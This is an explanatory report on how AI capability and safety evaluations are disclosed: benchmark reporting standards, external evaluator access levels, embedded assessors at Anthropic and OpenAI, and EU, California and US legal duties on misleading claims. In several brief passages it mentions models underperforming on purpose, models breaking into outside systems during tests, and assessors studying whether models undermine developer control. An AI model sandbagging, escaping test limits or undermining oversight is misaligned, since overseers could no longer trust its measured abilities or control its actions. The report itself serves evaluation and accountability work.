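Some of these requirements seem minor but can affect how a result should be read. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH". The score, reported by the company Artificial Analysis, is for MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. Comparing it with another model's score on a different MATH benchmark would mean comparing results on two different sets of questions.

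The provider's name matters because several companies may run the same downloadable model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that their versions can differ materially in ability, for instance because one accepts less text or stores the model's numbers less precisely. It also notes that answers still vary when the tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Reporting a temperature of zero therefore does not remove the need to repeat the test.

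The AAIMES Network post illustrates the margin of error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

If the tester also publishes the result for each question, readers can often draw a firmer conclusion. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. Their intervals, 71–87% and 83–94%, overlap. But suppose the second model got the same 80 right plus ten more. If two equally good models differed on ten questions, one of them would be right on all ten only about once in 500 tests. If the second model instead got 20 questions right that the first missed, and missed 10 that the first got right, the totals would be the same but the evidence that it is better would be much weaker.

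Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for publishing the variation between runs as well. The researchers had tested 14 leading models, running each task five times. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run. On 100 tasks, the first kind of agent reliably completes 70. If the second kind has a 70% chance at every task, it completes only about 17 of the 100 in all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second, because the failures change from run to run.

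The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. They examined transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and found that the most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which final scores alone could not have shown.

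### Three model reports scored against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and then all three researchers settled any disagreements. The researchers sent the results to the companies for comment.

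Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a specific result that would disprove its conclusion about the model's abilities.

Individual tests were documented much less thoroughly than those totals suggest. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. For versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

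The o3 report shows how an answer format can hide a difference between models. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But a reader who saw only the two equal scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

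Missing baselines had a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The added scores make the report more informative, but the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder format of that test than Gemini did.

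Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or a workable plan. Those would imply very different levels of risk.

These scores probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and some others had published no report at all for their best models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so someone less committed to it might weigh the criteria differently. Reporting has since improved in places. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives warning levels for its biology tests, which is much closer to what STREAM requires.

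### Gaps across 100,000 public results

Reuel and colleagues studied a far larger sample in less depth. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each was reported with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, that meant only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it also included the scaffold, the test plan and the limits on the run.

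They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the 50,461 groups lacked at least one of these details. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

These figures measure what reached a shared database, which imports results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. The import may have missed a setting that a developer stated in a long report, and some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature. The audit is therefore better evidence that settings get lost between the original report and the places where people compare models. It doesn't show that developers never publish their settings.

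For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold ignores the size of the test. The share with differences above the threshold is also much lower, at 7.2%, across all the pairs that more than one party had reported. Even so, when two published scores for a model differ, a reader cannot tell why without the test settings.

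### Rewriting a headline so that a rival can repeat the test

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Heron 2, "cannot break into company networks". The model, the benchmark and all the numbers here are invented. A disclosure that covers the main conditions could be this short:

> In September 2026, Heron 2 (build 0903) failed to take over any of the four simulated company networks in NetRange 1.2, with ten attempts at each. We used a version trained not to refuse, at maximum reasoning effort. It had a command line, no internet access and 50 million tokens per attempt. We ran it in NetRange's public scaffold and have published our prompts. The networks have no defenders. An attempt succeeds if a program confirms that the model copied a marked file from the main server. The best attempt completed 14 of 20 steps, and results were still improving at the token limit. Heron 1 completed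 at most six steps under the same conditions. The version of Heron 2 that customers can use, with its safeguards on, completed at most three steps. Before testing, we decided that a single success would delay the release. Two attempts stopped because a tool crashed, and we reran both. We built the model and paid for the test.

The disclosed conditions don't support the headline's "cannot", only "failed to, in ten attempts at each network". Zero successes in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% on any one network. The 14 steps and the rising curve suggest that a larger budget might be enough to succeed. The sentence reporting those results is the first one a marketing department would want to cut, which is a good reason for a standard to require it explicitly.

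A rival can repeat the test of the public version but not the main test, because only the developer has the version trained not to refuse. If the rival's attempts reach step ten when the developer reported three, one of them has made a mistake or the setups differ in a way the disclosure doesn't cover. If the results agree, they only mildly support the main result, since the safeguards may stop the public model before it reaches the difficult steps. But if a developer includes no repeatable result with an inability claim, outsiders can't check any of it.

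To meet STREAM's criteria, the company would also have to describe the threat, give an example task and predict how its next models will perform. These details could go in an appendix, with the full settings and logs.

### Should publication depend on disclosure?

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard when a result is embarrassing. Conferences, journals and leaderboards have more leverage because they can refuse to publish a score without its conditions. Arena already does this for one condition. It lists an unreleased model only if the developer confirms that it will release that same model.

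McCaslin and colleagues point to older fields that have benefited from common reporting rules, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. A rule makes sense because the tester already knows the settings and can write them down once, whereas thousands of readers would otherwise have to guess them.

Reuel and colleagues are wary of compulsory forms. They observe that documentation that people must fill in by hand has rarely caught on, partly because it repeats work already done for the model report. Their alternative, Evaluation Cards, collects public information in a standard format and shows what is missing. It sets no grades or pass mark.

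This avoids a lot of paperwork, but software can collect only what somebody has published, and their own audit found no plans or limits for any agent result. A short compulsory list would therefore still be useful, at least for safety claims. It could cover the model version, the test date, the questions, the tools, the budget, the scoring rule and anything the tester left out. Most of that fits in a paragraph, as with Heron 2, and the rest of a standard like STREAM could remain voluntary. The AAIMES Network post similarly proposes that disclosure be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk.

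Such a rule would miss many of the most important claims, because companies publish them in their own model reports and announcements, which journal editors cannot reject. Only customers, investors or the law can put pressure on those companies.

### Hazards, secrets and length

The most serious objection to disclosure is that some details could help an attacker. The AAIMES Network post addresses this by matching the details disclosed to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, and developers get the details of weaknesses they need to fix. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, may get sensitive material under suitable controls. For a biological weapons test, the public version might explain how experts wrote and checked the questions and include a harmless invented example.

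STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for omissions handled this way. How well this works depends on how independent the body is and how much it saw, which the public can't judge unless the statement covers both.

Safety concerns also explain only some of the omissions. Knowing the number of runs, the token limit or the score that would have changed the developer's decision doesn't enable anyone to make a pathogen. A developer that cites safety should have to name each item it has withheld, so that it doesn't use safety as an excuse to withhold harmless ones.

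Testers also withhold questions to keep them out of training data. The AAIMES Network post argues that they must keep most of a test private, not just a few questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. Testers can do this and still meet STREAM's request for an example because, as Reed and colleagues point out, publishing one question gives readers a good idea of the test and leaves nearly all of it secret.

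Commercial secrecy is a more reasonable objection to disclosing some conditions than others. A rival would probably gain little from knowing that a test allowed ten attempts, but a company may have spent months on a scaffold that its rivals would like to copy. The company can still describe what the scaffold lets the model do and report a second score from a public scaffold, much as ARC Prize now reports two scores for some models.

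Few people will read 28 answers for each of a dozen tests, so Reuel and colleagues show the same record in two ways. Researchers see the individual settings, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Developers' time is a tighter limit, since they often write model reports in a rush before a release. McCaslin and colleagues expect a template to make the writing quicker and less prone to error, because teams would no longer have to decide from scratch what to include.

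### Complete answers that are wrong

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions. A developer could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. The description is still useful because it lets readers see that the test is weak, but people may treat the mark as a safety rating. The AAIMES Network post also warns that rigid requirements can encourage gaming. If a checklist requires only that a report "describes the elicitation techniques", a vague paragraph may be enough to meet the requirement.

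Testers can also be mistaken about their own conditions. Before Anthropic's 2026 hacking incidents, the people running the exercises would have stated in good faith on a disclosure form that the models had no internet access. Only the records of what the models had done showed the error.

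## Checking the conditions: outside access and legal duties

Readers of a test report usually have to trust the tester's account of the conditions, and the tester may be mistaken or have a commercial reason to leave something out. Outsiders can't check how a developer tested an unreleased version of a model, or which runs it discarded, unless the developer gives them access. In 2026 some developers began to give much more access, and developers who publish misleading claims now face some legal risk.

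### What an outside tester needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
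|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts before release, read its reasoning, switch filters off, and try earlier checkpoints and a version trained not to refuse | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safeguards, and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it further on their own examples, and see the probability of each token | Settings, and how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
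| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal signals, and test the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, details of the training data, and the design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days |

Many outside tests have fallen short of even AL1. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run public benchmarks and try obvious attacks, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Although their independence makes them more trustworthy, their failure to find a dangerous ability in such a limited test is weak evidence that the ability is absent, for the same reasons as when a developer tests too little.

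Deeper access can also reveal things that more prompting would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts and makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of never seeing it:

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

At AL2, the tester can instead give the model the text of that answer and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, which gives the rate directly. This works only for answers the tester thinks to check. It is also harder with a reasoning model, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

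Even AL3 access to a finished model would miss some risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face long before outsiders would usually test a model. Other risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

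Developers have reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets or ways around the filters, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each tester can access and recording what testers do. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. It also recommends that testers see the system prompt, information about training, and the developer's own results and known weaknesses, where relevant. A developer and a tester could easily disagree about what is sufficient, but the standard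 is still useful as a common format because testers who follow it in their reports must state what access they had.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report.

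The earlier terms were much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Under the new terms, METR could see and publish more. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can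 at least tell whether the findings rest on evidence they cannot check.

METR's access also revealed that an accurate public statement had left out important uncertainty. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

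The difference matters because the figure was relevant to a safety decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have told readers that its best estimate was just under two and might be too low, without revealing anything about how it does research.

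Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to people at these companies. It has publicly disagreed about the warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can still be critical. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, a problem METR can't fix through good conduct.

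### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
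|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
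| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The terms affect what each assessor's report can show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one internal model but may publish results only about released ones. If the internal model behaves worse than the released ones, Transluce's public report could be accurate and still give readers too favourable a picture of OpenAI's models. The full version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

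Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off during a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as the monitor's records, before it could publish this. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

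NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right given Transluce's own description.

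These arrangements don't fit into one access level. Transluce's access to models is close to AL1, since it can send prompts and read the models' reasoning. But it will also see many transcripts of earlier training and tests, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. As of January 2026, they had not found any company allowing more than 20 business days, and six weeks is longer than that. Saying that outsiders "had AL1 access" would therefore be too vague, and a report should describe model access, information and time separately.

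### The EU's code of practice

Embedded assessors depend on voluntary agreements, but European law puts some pressure on developers to allow outside testing. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter sets requirements for testing the most capable models:

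- **Rigour (3.1).** Tests must measure what they are supposed to measure, carry over to conditions outside the test, and be reproducible.
- **Elicitation (3.2).** Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of missing an ability or of a model underperforming on purpose. They should at least match what realistic attackers could do, and the scaffolds and tools of expected use.
- **Safeguards (3.3).** Testers must examine whether safeguards work as planned and how people could get round them.
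- **Teams and resources (3.4).** Testers need suitable expertise, computing power, information and time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.
- **Outside evaluators (3.5).** Developers must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and can't find any.

These rules address several of the narrow conditions that make inability claims weak. A developer that tested a model without the tools attackers would use would have trouble showing that it had followed 3.2. But the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

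Most of the checking happens out of public view. Signatories send their full safety documentation to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model and test it. The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

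### California's ban on misleading safety claims

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to public statements. It bars developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

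The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake is not automatically exempt. If a developer wrote, and believed, that its model had no internet access during a dangerous test, a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to believe this without checking the outgoing connections.

The penalties apply to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. That is little money for the biggest companies, but a public finding that one had misled people about a catastrophe could harm it much more by reducing trust in it.

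In February 2026, Fortune reported an early complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if such a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Vague frameworks make enforcement difficult because it is hard to prove that a company misdescribed its compliance with a rule that has two plausible readings.

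### A detector with 98% accuracy

American consumer law already covers misleading performance figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the detector was right only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

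Even if the detector had been 98% accurate on academic papers, that would have been little use to a customer checking blog posts. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about such a product's effectiveness unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The order binds only Workado, but other companies can learn from it that evidence for an accuracy claim has to cover the kind of material customers will use the product on.

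### Half-truths in securities law

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it omits something important. Lawyers distinguish it from a pure omission, in which someone says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

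Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type whose use new international shipping rules would restrict. It did not discuss those rules in its public filings. After it announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell sharply, and an investor sued. The Court unanimously held that pure omissions don't violate Rule 10b-5(b), a central American rule against securities fraud, even where another rule requires disclosure. An omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes one of the company's statements misleading.

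An AI company that never mentions how well its model resists attack might have made a pure omission. If it announces that "no attack succeeded" but leaves out a second test in which a stronger attacker succeeded 80% of the time, it may have told a half-truth.

The rule covers statements connected with buying or selling securities, so it is most relevant to companies with public shareholders. Investors who sue must also show that the missing fact was important, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the investors lost money as a result. A lawsuit over a misleading benchmark score would often fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

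Regulators have already applied securities law to claims about AI products. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case with Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but the SEC found that most orders needed human help. The case concerned an ordinary product rather than a safety test, so it is only a rough guide to how the SEC would treat claims about what a model cannot do or how well its safeguards work.

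### Could liability lead companies to publish less?

A company that fears lawsuits may publish less. *Macquarie* adds to this incentive because, under Rule 10b-5(b), silence is safer than a half-truth. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and results, but a summary can be much shorter than the model reports that some companies now publish. Shorter reports would be a loss because outsiders have often found misleading claims by reading details that companies chose to disclose. It would be hard to measure how often fear of lawsuits leads companies to publish less, because outsiders rarely learn what a company left out.

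However, liability also gives companies a reason to state their test conditions. "No attack succeeded in 129 selected browser scenarios, with both filters on" is much easier to defend in court than "our browser agent is secure". Each extra detail could be wrong, but SB 53's exception protects developers who make reasonable mistakes in good faith.

Companies are most likely to respond by publishing nothing when publication is voluntary. The Supreme Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules after *Macquarie*. Similarly, a short compulsory list of test conditions would stop AI developers from avoiding liability by leaving them out. SB 53 already has a similar rule for redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and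 keep the unredacted version for five years.
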